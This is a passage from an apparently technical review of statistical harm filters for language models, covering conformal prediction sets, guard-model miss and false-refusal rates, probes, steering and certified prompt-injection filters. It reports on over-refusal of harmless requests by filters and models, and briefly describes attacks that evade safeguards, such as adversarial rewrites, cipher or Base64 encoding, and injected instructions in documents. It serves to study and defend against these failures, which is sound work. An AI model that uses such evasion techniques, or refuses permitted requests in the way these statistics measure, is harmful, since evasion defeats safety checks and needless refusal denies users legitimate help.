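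Wang and Dobriban criticise the cautious rule for ignoring labels outside the set. Those labels are improbable, but one of them might be catastrophic. For a set S and an action a, they measure the worst expected loss that is compatible with coverage:

L = worst loss inside S + α × (worst loss outside S − worst loss inside S),

where the second term counts only if it is positive. Suppose that a false refusal costs 1, a miss costs 100 and correct actions cost nothing. With the set {benign} and α = 5%, answering has a worst expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5, while refusing costs 1. The filter should refuse even though the set contains only "benign". Answering becomes the better choice only when α is below 1%.

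The formula assumes that coverage holds for every individual input, which no method can guarantee in general. But Wang and Dobriban use it with ordinary marginal coverage and report fewer critical mistakes in medical diagnosis and other safety-critical tasks. The operator of a harm filter should choose α based on how much worse a miss is than a false refusal, and the conventional 5% may be far too lax.

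### Why harmful actions need their own test

Good coverage does not prevent harmful actions if the decision rule can choose one even when the true label is in the set. Rule B does this whenever it answers a weapons request whose set is {benign, weapons}. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, study the problem in medical imaging, where a system might send a patient with melanoma to routine follow-up even though melanoma is in the set. They measure the share of severe cases that receive a harmful action, so a large number of healthy patients cannot make the error rate look low.

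Their method extends Wang and Dobriban's. When choosing a set, it adds a penalty if the resulting action would be harmful for a severe case, and the penalty grows with the estimated probability that the case is severe. Varying the penalty's strength produces a list of candidate policies. The method then tests each policy's coverage and rate of harmful actions on separate labelled data, correcting for the number of tests. Among the policies that pass both tests, it selects the one with the lowest average loss.

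On COVID-19 chest X-rays, the rate of harmful actions on severe cases fell from 4.68% under Wang and Dobriban's approach to 0.54%. The average loss tripled from 0.391 to 1.181, though always choosing the safe action would have raised it to 2.935. On skin lesion images, the rate of harmful actions fell from 1.84% to 0.66%. The losses are based on values that experts assigned to each action, and no patients were treated on the basis of the results. When Li and Yu added a referral option and assigned it a low enough loss, the policy with the lowest average loss referred every patient. Rule C has the same weakness if the operator sets the loss for escalation too low.

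A low observed error rate is also weak evidence of a low true rate when there are few cases. Li and Yu could certify that the overall error rate was within a 5% limit for the X-rays and the skin images. They could not do so for squamous-cell carcinoma, a rarer skin cancer, even though they saw no errors in 42 cases. After correction for multiple tests, the true rate could have been as high as 21.6%. They could not certify anything at a 1% limit. For the X-rays, that would have required at least 1,233 severe cases without an error, and the test data contained 366.

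Rules A and C need no separate test of the miss rate if class-conditional coverage holds for every harm category, because under these rules a miss is always a coverage error. A filter with marginal coverage, or one that weighs losses as in Wang and Dobriban's approach, needs one. The simplest test is to run the complete filter on labelled harmful requests and count how many it answers. If it answers none, 59 requests are enough to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%, and 299 are enough for a limit of 1%. Showing a 1% limit for each of twelve harm categories, with 95% confidence in all twelve at once, takes 546 requests per category, or 6,552 in all, again with none answered.

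## Experiments with sets of harm categories

No published experiment appears to have run a set-valued filter and a single-label filter on the same requests and compared their false refusals at an equal miss rate. The closest test is in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026). Their filter uses 14 labels, one for benign requests and 13 for different kinds of risk. They measured how often its sets contain the true label and how large the sets are.

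### Either a set or a label

Split conformal prediction takes all its labels from a calibration sample that the operator collects in advance. Online conformal prediction instead adjusts the threshold as requests arrive. Most versions need the true label after each prediction, or at least some sign of whether the set contained it. A harm filter seldom gets either, because usually nobody checks its decision to answer or refuse a request. Labels come only from the requests that it passes to a person or a stronger model.

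In the problem Skalse and colleagues set up, the filter must either output a set or obtain the true label for each request, and cannot do both. It therefore gets no feedback on whether the sets it outputs are right.

Each set contains every label whose probability is within m of the highest one, where m is a number between 0 and 1. For the earlier example of a request scored as benign 0.48, weapons 0.30, violence 0.17 and other 0.05, m = 0.2 gives {benign, weapons} and m = 0.4 adds violence. At m = 0 the set contains only the top label, so the filter acts as a single-label filter. The top label is always included, so the set is never empty.

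Once m reaches the top probability, here 0.48, the set includes every label, even one with a probability of zero. For smaller m, Skalse and colleagues prove that the set has at most 1 + (1 − p)/(p − m) labels, where p is the top probability. If p is 0.6, the set has at most three labels at m = 0.4 and all 14 at m = 0.6.

The algorithm chooses m from a fixed list, such as 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and learns from a reward which value works best. Asking for a label earns nothing, and neither does a set that omits the true label. A set that contains it earns

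1 − m(1 − β),

where the operator picks β between 0 and 1. With β = 0.75, a correct set earns 1 at m = 0, 0.90 at m = 0.4 and 0.75 at m = 1. A higher β reduces the penalty for large sets, so the algorithm favours coverage more.

Each request then goes through these steps:

1. With a small probability ε, the filter asks for the label and outputs no set.
2. If it asked, it works out what every m on the list would have earned on this request. It lowers the running total of each m by that value's shortfall, 1 minus the reward, divided by ε.
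3. If it did not ask, it draws an m at random, strongly favouring values with high totals, and outputs the corresponding set.

Dividing by ε compensates for the requests without a label. If one request in twenty gets a label, each label counts twenty times, so the totals are right on average. Because m is random, the same request can receive different sets at different times, which an operator might find hard to explain to a user.

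This algorithm also chooses its questions at random, so reviewers see a sample of all requests, including those that are easy to classify. Rule C, described earlier, instead escalates mixed sets, which are the doubtful cases. Skalse and colleagues prove that choosing the questions more cleverly cannot improve the worst-case guarantee, though it might help when the requests follow some pattern.

### What the bound guarantees

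Unlike split conformal prediction, this method does not need exchangeability. Its guarantee holds for any sequence of requests fixed in advance, even one put together by an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier and the algorithm. The guarantee does not cover a user who rewords a request after seeing it refused, which is a natural way to attack a filter.

For T requests and a list of |M| values, with ε set to 1/T^(1/3), the expected coverage is at least

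β − (2√(ln |M|) + 1) / T^(1/3).

One test stream has 6,404 prompts, and the main experiment uses six values. The cube root of 6,404 is about 18.57 and the numerator is about 3.68, so the deduction is 0.198. An operator who sets β = 0.95 is therefore guaranteed only about 75% coverage. Even β = 1 guarantees only 80%, and the reward then does not depend on set size, so outputting every label every time is optimal. To guarantee 95% coverage with β = 0.99, the operator would need a stream of about 777,000 requests.

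Part of the shortfall arises because Skalse and colleagues count requests that the filter sends for labelling as uncovered. At this stream length, those make up 5.4% of requests, or about 345. Among the requests that receive a set, the coverage guarantee for β = 0.95 is roughly 79%.

The bound is also an average over the algorithm's random choices, but a second bound covers a single run with a chosen level of confidence. For the same stream, with β = 0.95 and 95% confidence, the second bound guarantees coverage of only about 25%. Actual coverage was well above the bounds, but an operator who wants a proven guarantee gets only a weak one for a stream this short.

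Both bounds concern marginal coverage, so neither puts a useful limit on missed harm when harmful requests are rare.

### Results on WildGuardMix

The test prompts come from WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts labelled by type of risk. Some are worded plainly, and others are adversarial rewrites, worded to get past a safeguard. The 13 risk labels cover privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious use. Skalse and colleagues dropped the prompts in the catch-all category "others" because these had no consistent detailed label, but a real filter would have to handle them.

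They trained their classifier, a small language model called DistilBERT, on 10,719 plain prompts and no rewritten ones. On a separate test set, it chose the correct label for 78.5% of 834 plain prompts and 59.1% of 793 rewritten ones. Its macro-F1 score, which combines precision and recall and weights every label equally, was only 0.39, so it must have done badly on several of the 14 labels.

They then ran the filter ten times on a stream of 8,584 plain prompts and ten times on a stream of 6,404 rewritten ones. As expected, a given level of coverage required larger sets on the rewritten prompts. With β = 0.75, the length of the list of m values made a large difference on that stream:

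| | 8 values of m | 64 values of m |
|---|---|---|
| Average set size | 5.75 | 2.99 |
| Measured coverage | 77.6% | 72.1% |
| Coverage where the filter output a set (approximate) | 82% | 76% |
| Coverage guaranteed by the bound | 54% | 48% |

The last two rows follow from the published query rate and formula. Longer lists than 64 changed little.

A short list of m values probably produces large sets because of the jump to all 14 labels. With values 0.14 apart, the algorithm often has to choose between an m that misses too many true labels and one that gives many doubtful requests the full set. A longer list lets it choose an m just short of the jump.

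The reward adds to the problem. At β = 0.75, outputting every label earns 0.75 per request, while outputting only the top label would earn about 0.59 if the classifier were as accurate on the stream as on the test set. Each correct set at m = 0.4 earns 0.90, so m = 0.4 must cover more than 83% of requests to beat full sets. On image data, Skalse and colleagues found that many values of β made either m = 0 or m = 1 the best choice, and they describe picking β as fairly delicate. A harm filter that refuses whenever the set contains a harm category would refuse every request at m = 1.

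With 64 values, sets of about three labels contained the true label for roughly 76% of the rewritten prompts that received a set. The top label alone was correct for 59% of the rewritten prompts in the test set. The figures come from different samples, but the 17-point gap is too large for that to explain, so the sets include many true labels that a single-label filter misses.

That still does not show that the filter makes better decisions. Skalse and colleagues report neither a miss rate nor a false refusal rate, although they could compute both from the labels. The published averages put some limits on these rates.

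Only one of the 14 labels is "benign", so every set with two or more labels contains at least one harm category. If a share f of the sets has two or more labels, the average size is at most 1 + 13f, because no set has more than 14 labels. So f is at least 15% when the average is 2.99, and at least 37% when it is 5.75. Rule A, which refuses whenever the set contains a harm category, would refuse at least those shares of the requests that receive a set. The true shares are probably much higher, since these minimums assume that every set with two or more labels contains all 14. If those sets had five labels each, f would be about half when the average is 2.99.

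The averages do not show how many of the refused prompts were harmless. The large sets might all belong to harmful prompts, in which case they would cause no over-refusal (excessive refusal of harmless requests), or most might belong to harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

The miss rate is just as uncertain. With 64 values, the filter output a set without the true label for about 22.5% of the stream. If half of the prompts were harmful, and every error occurred on a harmful prompt and led to an answer, the miss rate under rule A would be 45%. It could also be close to zero, because confusing one kind of harm with another counts as a coverage error but still leads to a refusal. With 13 risk labels and a weak classifier, many of the errors are probably of this kind. Coverage of all 14 labels is therefore a poor measure of either error rate.

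Rule A still has the weakness described earlier when sets are built this way. The filter answers a request only if "benign" is the top label and leads the second label by more than m. It can therefore answer a request whose risk is spread over several categories and refuse a less dangerous one whose risk falls in a single category.

### The price of having few labels

Skalse and colleagues also ran adaptive conformal inference, an older online method that receives the true label after every prediction. (The later section on live requests explains how it updates its threshold.) They started it with a calibration sample of 2,141 plain prompts. Their own method used labels for about 5% of requests and chose among 32 values of m.

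The older method produced smaller sets at similar coverage, as expected with about twenty times as many labels. Skalse and colleagues call the gap "surprisingly small". This is the most encouraging result for filter operators, who cannot label every request but may be able to label one in twenty.

However, the test was easier than the theory allows for. Each run went through one kind of prompt in random order, so the only shift was from the plain prompts in the classifier's training data to the rewritten ones in the stream. Prompts in random order are exchangeable, so an operator could use a simpler method, split conformal prediction, with the first 345 rewritten prompts labelled as a calibration sample. This would guarantee 95% average coverage on the rest, or about 90% on the whole stream if the labelled prompts count as uncovered. For the same number of labels, the online method guarantees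 75% at β = 0.95. Its guarantee is weaker because it also holds for non-exchangeable sequences, which the safety test did not include.

Skalse and colleagues tested a sudden change by switching from 10,000 clean photographs to 20,000 distorted ones. Coverage fell but recovered quickly and stayed above the bound. They also built a version that corrects β as it runs, because coverage is usually higher than the operator asked for and the sets are larger than they need to be. If the target is 90% and estimated coverage so far is 94%, this version uses β = 0.86 for the next period, which is as long as everything before it. On images, the correction brought coverage closer to the target and made the sets smaller.

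### A separate threshold for each kind of toxicity

*Conformal LLM Multi-label Text Classification with Binary Relevance Approach* (Örnbratt and Hallberg Szabadváry, 2025) tests the class-conditional approach, where each harm category has its own threshold, on toxic comments from Wikipedia. Örnbratt's master's thesis, *Applying Conformal Prediction for LLM Multi-Label Text Classification* (2025), gives the details. People wrote these comments to each other, not to a language model, and the experiment includes no system that answers or refuses requests.

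The data contain 159,571 comments, about nine in ten harmless. A toxic comment can have several of six labels: toxic, severe toxic, insult, obscene, threat and identity hate. Örnbratt added a seventh label, "non-toxic", for comments with none of the six. He trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to estimate a separate probability for each label, and calibrated each label's threshold on the comments with that label.

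At an error level of 1%, some sets contained all seven labels, including "non-toxic". These sets came from a model that Örnbratt trained on only 20% of the comments, with 60% reserved for calibration. The other model was trained on 60% and calibrated on 15%, and its sets were smaller by an average of 0.2 labels at the same error level. This difference is substantial because true label sets average only 1.1 labels. More calibration data made the thresholds more stable but did not make up for a weaker classifier.

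Empty sets first appeared in the better-trained model, at an error level of 5%, and both models produced many at 20%. The better-trained model's predicted labels also overlapped most with the true labels near 5%. Örnbratt treats an empty set as a useful abstention that lets a moderation team pass the request to a person.

At high error levels, though, many empty sets probably belong to ordinary harmless comments. A 20% error level allows the filter to leave out the label "non-toxic" for one harmless comment in five. If the model gives this label a probability of at least 0.99 for four-fifths of harmless comments, a comment with 0.98 loses it, and the set is empty because nothing in the comment looks toxic. Sending it to a reviewer wastes time on a comment that was easy for the model to classify. A lower error level would remove such empty sets.

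Overall coverage on the test comments closely followed the target, but this is weak evidence of good coverage on rare labels, because most comments have "non-toxic" as their only true label. Accuracy on single labels has the same flaw. The better-trained model was 99.7% accurate on "threat", but a model that never used the label would do about as well, since only about 0.3% of comments contain a threat.

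### How little 62 threats can guarantee

The smaller calibration sample has 21,515 non-toxic comments and only 62 threats. To allow for bad luck in the sample, Örnbratt adds a correction to the chosen error level ε:

E = ε + √(ln(1/δ) / (2h)),

where h is the number of calibration examples for the label. The true error rate then exceeds E with a probability of at most δ, which he sets at 5%. For non-toxic comments the correction is 0.8 percentage points. For severe toxicity, with 259 examples, it is 7.6 points, and for threats it is 15.5 points. An operator who asks for an error rate of 1% on threats can therefore rely only on 16.5%, and one who asks for 5% can rely on 20.5%. Örnbratt concludes that about 15.5% is the lowest error rate that the sample can support for threats, and that a moderation service would find this very hard to justify.

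The formula overstates the uncertainty for small error rates because it has to hold for every possible rate, including those near 50%, where results vary most by chance. The exact distribution of coverage, described earlier, gives much tighter limits. With 62 examples and an error level of 5%, the threshold is the 60th lowest score, and the true error rate is at most 9.8% with 95% confidence. If the operator uses the highest of the 62 scores as the threshold, the limit falls to 4.7%. But a threshold loose enough to catch the least obvious threat in the sample will also add "threat" to the sets of more harmless comments, and the study does not report how many.

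Neither calculation achieves a 1% error rate for "threat". The basic procedure needs 99 examples for that rate, and "threat" has only 62, so it would go into every set. Under rule A, one such category makes the filter refuse every request. An operator can collect more examples, merge "threat" with a related label or accept a higher error rate for it. Örnbratt suggests leaving rare labels to human reviewers, as an earlier study of customer emails did with labels that had fewer than 1,000 examples.

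### Reading harm from a model's activations

DistilBERT and BERT take a request's text as input. A filter can instead use information from the language model that is about to answer the request. As that model processes the request, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a small classifier called a probe can detect signs of harm in them. This takes less compute because it requires no second language model, and a probe could in principle supply a probability for each harm category.

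Most probes in the recent literature use only two labels, even when the data have more. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes a system that gives a risk score for each policy. Its probe reads the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and outputs "harmful" or "benign". Two of its three datasets have 14 and 12 harm categories, but training reduces them to the same two classes, so an operator could not build sets of categories from the resulting scores.

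Some methods in *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) average the activations of example requests within each of 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, which gives 43 reference points. Dividing harmless requests into categories makes sense for a set-valued filter, because a single "benign" label has to cover everything from recipes to questions about poisons in crime novels. A filter could learn more about the crime-novel questions if they had their own label.

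Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, use a probe to predict whether the model itself will refuse a request. On seven models, the probe's AUROC was between 0.992 and 0.996. (The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The system returns the model's refusal if the probe's score is above an upper cutoff, generates an answer normally if it is below a lower cutoff, and checks how the model's reply begins if it is in between. This has the same structure as a filter that escalates its middle band. However, the probe predicts the model's behaviour rather than the harm in the request, so it reproduces the model's false refusals along with the justified ones.

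A high AUROC also does not determine where to put the cutoff. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.93 for probes for unsafe prompts on XSTest, a collection of prompts that tests whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. On OR-Bench, a similar collection, the AUROCs were between 0.67 and 0.84. The probes used a default cutoff, an estimated probability of one half, that had not been tuned on data. At that cutoff, they would have blocked about a third of the harmless OR-Bench requests. An untuned set-valued filter would risk the same kind of over-refusal in every harm category.

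### Steering with seven harm scores

*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes CAM-Steer, a system that scores a prompt for several harm categories at once: hate, drugs, financial crime, privacy, self-harm, sexual content and violence. It uses the scores to steer the model rather than to filter prompts, which means that it changes the model's activations to push it towards a safe response.

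The scoring resembles a calibrated set-valued filter. For each category, the system measures how similar the prompt's activations are to the average for 200 unsafe examples and to the average for 200 safe ones, and takes the difference. It then uses held-out examples to rescale this difference into a score, where 0 is the level that 95% of safe examples stay below and 1 is the median of the unsafe examples. The categories with a score above 0 form a set. If the set is empty, the system does not intervene.

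These cutoffs limit false labels but not missed ones. Each category is meant to have a false alarm on about 5% of safe examples, and the measured rate was 5.6%. With seven categories, up to 39% of safe prompts could have at least one false alarm. Wang and colleagues checked for side effects on new, harmless prompts from ordinary benchmarks. With the same calibration method, the system steered Qwen3-8B on none of them, Llama-3.1-8B on 3.8% and Gemma-2-9B on 16.2%. Gemma would be unusable if each intervention were a refusal, but a low score changes the model only slightly, and Gemma's benchmark results did not suffer.

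The scores separate the categories moderately well. The AUROC for each category, averaged over the three models, was between 0.74 and 0.86. For a single model and category, it ranged from 0.65 to 0.97. Some of the weakness may come from the labels. The examples are from BeaverTails, a dataset that labels pairs of questions and answers, while the scores depend on the question alone. A harmful question with a safe answer may therefore have been counted as safe.

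The study does report refusals of harmless prompts. CAM-Steer left them unchanged on Qwen and slightly reduced them on Llama and Gemma, but the comparison with other steering methods covers only Llama. The study's main safety measure is the share of 1,400 harmful prompts that did not lead to a harmful response, as judged by another language model. Its measure of over-refusal is the score on 200 harmless XSTest prompts, where a higher score means fewer refusals:

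| Method, on Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful prompts blocked | Score on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 72.4% | 94.5% |
| CAA (one fixed push for every prompt) | 87.1% | 85.0% |
| AdaSteer (strength depends on the prompt) | 79.4% | 98.5% |
| AlphaSteer | 77.1% | 99.0% |
| CAM-Steer (seven harm scores) | 92.7% | 96.0% |

CAM-Steer blocked the most harmful prompts and did slightly better on harmless ones than the unmodified model. That 1.5-point difference is only three prompts out of 200 and could easily be chance. The 22-prompt gap between CAM-Steer and CAA is much less likely to be chance. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer did better than CAM-Steer on harmless prompts but let through more than twice as many harmful ones.

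The methods in the table differ in more than their use of categories, so Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the seven categories by replacing parts of their own system. With one harm score and one steering direction instead of seven, the share of harmful prompts blocked fell by 5.8 points on Qwen, 4.8 on Llama and 1.3 on Gemma. When they kept the seven scores but steered only in the direction of the highest-scoring category, the share fell by 0.7, 2.1 and 0.2 points, respectively. Acting on a single category therefore kept nearly all the benefit of having seven on Qwen and Gemma, and a little over half of it on Llama.

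This comes closest to comparing one harm category with several, and the advantage of using several is small. Wang and colleagues did not report how the reduced versions treated harmless prompts. A version with one harm score might block fewer harmful prompts simply because it steers less often. If so, it might also refuse fewer harmless ones.

Identifying several categories matters more when the response depends on the type of harm. In one example, a prompt combined self-harm with violence. Some of the other methods began with supportive advice, which suits self-harm, and then gave dangerous information related to violence. A filter that only refuses needs to recognise just one of the two categories. An operator who wants to offer help to people at risk and withhold dangerous details in the same reply needs both labels, which a set can provide.

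## Experiments with single-label filters: false refusals and guaranteed miss rates

A set-valued filter has to perform better than the single-label filters that operators can already use. Recent tests measure how often those filters miss harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. Single-label filters can also have a guaranteed miss rate, so a guarantee alone doesn't make a set-valued filter better.

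### Guard models on ordinary prompts

In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 57% of them harmful. The harmful prompts cover nine kinds of risk and ten attack techniques. The harmless ones come from real conversations with ChatGPT. Three large language models labelled every prompt by majority vote.

PolyGuard-8B, the best model on prompts, missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and refused 9.1% of harmless ones. If those rates held on traffic that is 2% harmful, about five in six refusals would be mistakes.

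Wu and colleagues rank the models by F1 score, which combines the share of refused prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are refused. PolyGuard-8B scored 91.2%, Qwen3Guard-8B came second with 88.4%, and the average was 75.8%. These scores make weak models look better than they are, because so many of the test prompts are harmful. A filter that refuses everything would score about 70%, and five of the 18 models scored clearly less than that.

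ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard-2 refuse harmless prompts far more often than they miss harmful ones, while WildGuard, LlamaGuard-4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard do the reverse. Some of this difference may only reflect each model's cutoff, since a more lenient cutoff produces fewer false refusals but more misses. One false-refusal rate and one miss rate per model are therefore not enough to tell which model would refuse fewer harmless prompts at the same miss rate.

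Some of the models also name the type of harm, which a filter must do to output a set of harm categories. Of these, gpt-oss-safeguard did best, with an F1 score of 62.3%. PolyGuard-8B scored only 16.6%, although it was the best at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The test's nine categories may not match those PolyGuard learned in training. A set-valued filter built on PolyGuard's categories would probably need large sets to cover each category reliably.

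All these figures are averages over attack techniques. On prompts that hide the request in a code, such as a Caesar cipher or Base64, PolyGuard-8B's F1 score fell to 4.6%, and the best of the 18 models reached 55%. As with rare harm categories, a limit on the overall miss rate gives little protection against rare attack techniques.

### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

The XSTest collection has 250 harmless prompts, such as questions about killing a computer process, and 200 harmful ones. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents ARBITER, a guard model that should suit such prompts. Before giving a verdict, it writes the best case that the prompt is harmless, the best case that it is harmful, and a short comparison of the two. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*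 (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) then replaces this text with 32 internal vectors. The resulting model, LR-GUARD, is 19 times faster when handling one request at a time.

| Guard model, on XSTest | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 20.0% | 3.2% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 22.5% | 6.8% |
| GradSafe (Llama-3.1-8B) | 6.5% | 9.6% |
| RLShield (Llama-2-7B) | 3.5% | 11.6% |
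| RLShield (Llama-3.1-8B) | 9.0% | 3.6% |
| ARBITER | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| LR-GUARD | 4.5% | 4.0% |

The false refusal rates in the first five rows follow from the published precision and recall. ARBITER has a lower miss rate and a lower false refusal rate than LlamaGuard4-12B, so reducing missed harm doesn't have to mean more false refusals. The smaller gaps are weak evidence of a real difference because they involve few prompts. ARBITER's 4.8% is 12 prompts, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 8%.

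On another collection, WildJailbreak, two guard models have almost the same miss rate, so their false refusals can be compared. ARBITER missed 3.9% of the harmful prompts and refused 7.6% of the harmless ones, while AprielGuard missed about 4% and refused 31%. Switching from AprielGuard to ARBITER thus removed about three quarters of the false refusals, although both assign one label per request. A test of set-valued filters should use the same guard model for the set-valued and single-label filters, because a difference this large between guard models could easily be mistaken for an effect of the sets.

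XSTest also gives too favourable a picture of ARBITER. Islam and colleagues trained three versions of it, each on a different dataset, and tested all three on each dataset. Each cell below gives the share of harmless prompts refused, then the share of harmful prompts missed:

| Trained on | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 13.5% / 14.0% | 12.3% / 15.5% | 3.0% / 22.1% |
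| WildGuardMix | 38.5% / 7.8% | 6.2% / 13.7% | 5.2% / 12.2% |
| ToxicChat | 12.6% / 26.1% | 6.7% / 36.3% | 2.3% / 9.7% |

The version trained on WildGuardMix, which refused 4.8% of the harmless prompts on XSTest, refused 38.5% on AEGIS2.0. LR-GUARD showed a similar gap, refusing 4.0% on XSTest and 40.1% on AEGIS2.0. No single number describes a guard model's over-refusal, because the rate depends on which harmless prompts are used to test it and who decided they were harmless.

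A better cutoff could fix only part of this. The version trained on WildGuardMix misses fewer harmful AEGIS2.0 prompts than the version trained on AEGIS2.0 itself, so an operator could accept more misses in exchange for fewer refusals. But the version trained on ToxicChat is worse at separating harmful AEGIS2.0 prompts from harmless ones, which a cutoff can't fix. It refuses about as many harmless prompts as the version trained on AEGIS2.0 and misses nearly twice as many harmful ones.

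### Refusals that a better filter cannot remove

Many systems have more than one safeguard, and each can refuse a harmless request. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, combined seven safeguards, including an 8-billion-parameter guard model, around an open language model. A request had to pass all seven. Four have an adjustable cutoff, and the researchers set each cutoff to block 1% of a separate collection of 805 general instructions, so together those four would block at most 4% of it.

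Alotaibi and Ahmed measured false refusals on harder prompts, using 400 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts from OR-Bench and harmless counterparts of 100 harmful requests. The complete stack had a false refusal rate of 83%, while an estimate from testing the seven safeguards one at a time was only 60%. The safeguards run in sequence, and some change the prompt or the way the model answers, so a later safeguard may receive a different input than it did in its own test.

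False refusals add up across safeguards, as they do across harm categories under rule A. This limits what a set-valued filter could achieve as one of several safeguards, because even a perfect guard model would change little for users if the other safeguards would still refuse most of the same harmless requests.

The model behind the filter can also refuse harmless prompts. In the steering experiments described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B scored 94.5% on harmless XSTest prompts with no intervention and no filter. Suppose that the model refuses 5.5% of harmless prompts by itself. Users would see that refusal rate even if the filter made no false refusals. If the filter refused 4.8% of harmless prompts, the total would be between 5.5% and 10.3%, depending on how many prompts both would refuse.

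Therefore, no filter, whether set-valued or single-label, can bring the rate of false refusals below the model's own. When a filter and the model falsely refuse mostly the same requests, improving the filter helps very few people. A fair comparison would run both filters in front of the same model and report how often that model refuses without a filter.

### Certifying a filter that only blocks or allows

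A recall floor does not even require a score. As described earlier, Jawad and colleagues obtain one by selecting among different versions of a guard model's instructions. In their simpler method, CPS, the operator proceeds as follows:

1. An automatic prompt optimiser writes 20 versions of the instructions, using only training examples.
2. The guard model judges the same held-out attacks under each version, and the operator counts the misses.
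3. From each count, the operator computes an upper confidence bound on the true miss rate and discards every version whose bound exceeds the permitted limit.
4. Of the versions that remain, the operator picks the one that lets through the most harmless held-out examples.

The bound in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. On XSTest, for example, ARBITER missed 6 of 200 harmful prompts, or 3%. If its true miss rate were 5.8%, it would miss 6 or fewer only 5% of the time. So with 95% confidence, the true rate is at most 5.8%.

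Testing 20 versions creates a further problem, since one of them may do well on the held-out attacks by luck. CPS divides an overall 10% chance of error by 20, so each version has to pass a test with only a 0.5% chance of error. This correction matters more when there are few attacks. In a dataset with 149 held-out attacks, a version can miss at most five (3.4%) and still be certified as meeting a 10% limit on its miss rate. If it were the only version tested, it could miss nine (6.0%). In the largest dataset, which has 903 attacks, a version can miss 67 (7.4%) even after the correction.

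If none of the 20 versions passes, CPS returns no filter. The second method, CRISP, writes new versions in rounds. Each round, it takes the certified version that lets through the largest number of harmless training examples and uses a language model to rewrite it to block fewer of them. It also takes the uncertified version that misses the fewest training attacks and has the model rewrite it to miss even fewer. The rewriting prompt includes a few of the mistakes, all from the training data.

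The search could overfit to the held-out attacks, because their results steer it. CRISP therefore limits the information the search receives about them. For each version, it first computes a bound from the training attacks and rejects the version if that bound is too high, without using the held-out attacks. Otherwise it also computes a bound from the held-out attacks. If this bound is lower than the training bound, the search receives only a signal that the check succeeded. If not, it receives a rounded result, which uses up part of a fixed budget. The search stops when the budget is gone. CRISP uses the harmless held-out examples only for the final choice.

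### How many harmless inputs the certified filters let through

Jawad and colleagues tested both methods on two prompt-injection datasets. In BIPIA, the attacks are instructions hidden inside documents, and in Deepset they are direct attempts to override a model's instructions. Each cell gives the share of harmless test inputs that the filter let through, with the share of attacks that it missed in brackets:

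| Guard model and data | Method | Limit of 10% | Limit of 20% | Limit of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, BIPIA | CPS | 84% (6%) | 86% (12%) | 88% (25%) |
| gpt-4o-mini, BIPIA | CRISP | 58% (2%) | 86% (11%) | 86% (20%) |
| gpt-4o-mini, Deepset | CPS | none certified | 97% (5%) | 96% (16%) |
| gpt-4o-mini, Deepset | CRISP | 83% (2%) | 95% (13%) | 96% (11%) |
| gpt-5.4-mini, BIPIA | CPS | none certified | none certified | 86% (17%) |
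| gpt-5.4-mini, BIPIA | CRISP | 78% (1%) | 85% (14%) | 89% (18%) |
| gpt-5.4-mini, Deepset | CPS | none certified | 99% (9%) | 100% (15%) |
| gpt-5.4-mini, Deepset | CRISP | 94% (4%) | 99% (5%) | 100% (9%) |

Every certified filter stayed within its miss-rate limit on the test data. CRISP certified a filter in all twelve cases, while CPS failed to in four. But with gpt-4o-mini on BIPIA and a limit of 10%, CRISP refused 42% of the harmless inputs, compared with 16% for CPS. Its filter was much stricter than the limit required, missing only 2% of attacks.

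Selecting instructions gives an operator less control than setting a cutoff on a score. The operator can move a cutoff in small steps until the miss rate is just low enough, but instructions change in jumps, and nobody can predict how far a rewrite will move the two error rates. To check the guarantee, Jawad and colleagues also repeated the CRISP experiment on 50 random splits of BIPIA. No certified filter exceeded its limit, but the average miss rate was 9% under a limit of 20% and 15% under a limit of 30%. The filters were about twice as strict as necessary, so they probably blocked some harmless inputs that they could have let through.

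The guarantee added little over-refusal compared with ordinary filters, though. PIGuard, a dedicated classifier without a guarantee, missed 15% of the BIPIA attacks and let through 86% of the harmless inputs. CRISP, using gpt-4o-mini and a limit of 20%, missed 11% of the attacks and also let through 86% of the harmless inputs. With its unimproved instructions, gpt-4o-mini let through 90% of the harmless inputs but missed 60% of the attacks. Google's Model Armor let through 98% and missed 94%, so it would have ranked first on over-refusal alone.

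These results are weak evidence of how many harmless requests a harm filter would refuse, because the data come from a different task. A document without a hidden instruction is easier to recognise as harmless than a crime novelist's question about poison. Two further tests checked a model's replies for leaked system prompts and for private information, with a limit of 30%. CPS let through 78% of the harmless replies in the leakage test and 97% in the privacy test, while CRISP let through 60% and 96%. The rates differed this much between two tasks even with the same guard model and method, which is a good reason not to apply them to requests about weapons or self-harm.

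The limits are also lax. A filter for weapons requests should surely miss far fewer than 10%. With 20 versions to test, certifying a limit of 1% takes at least 528 held-out attacks, and the chosen version must not miss any. Testing a single version would take 230, because it needs no correction for multiple tests. Jawad and colleagues leave filters with several categories to future work, but a set-valued filter with class-conditional coverage already handles them if the guard model gives a probability for each category.

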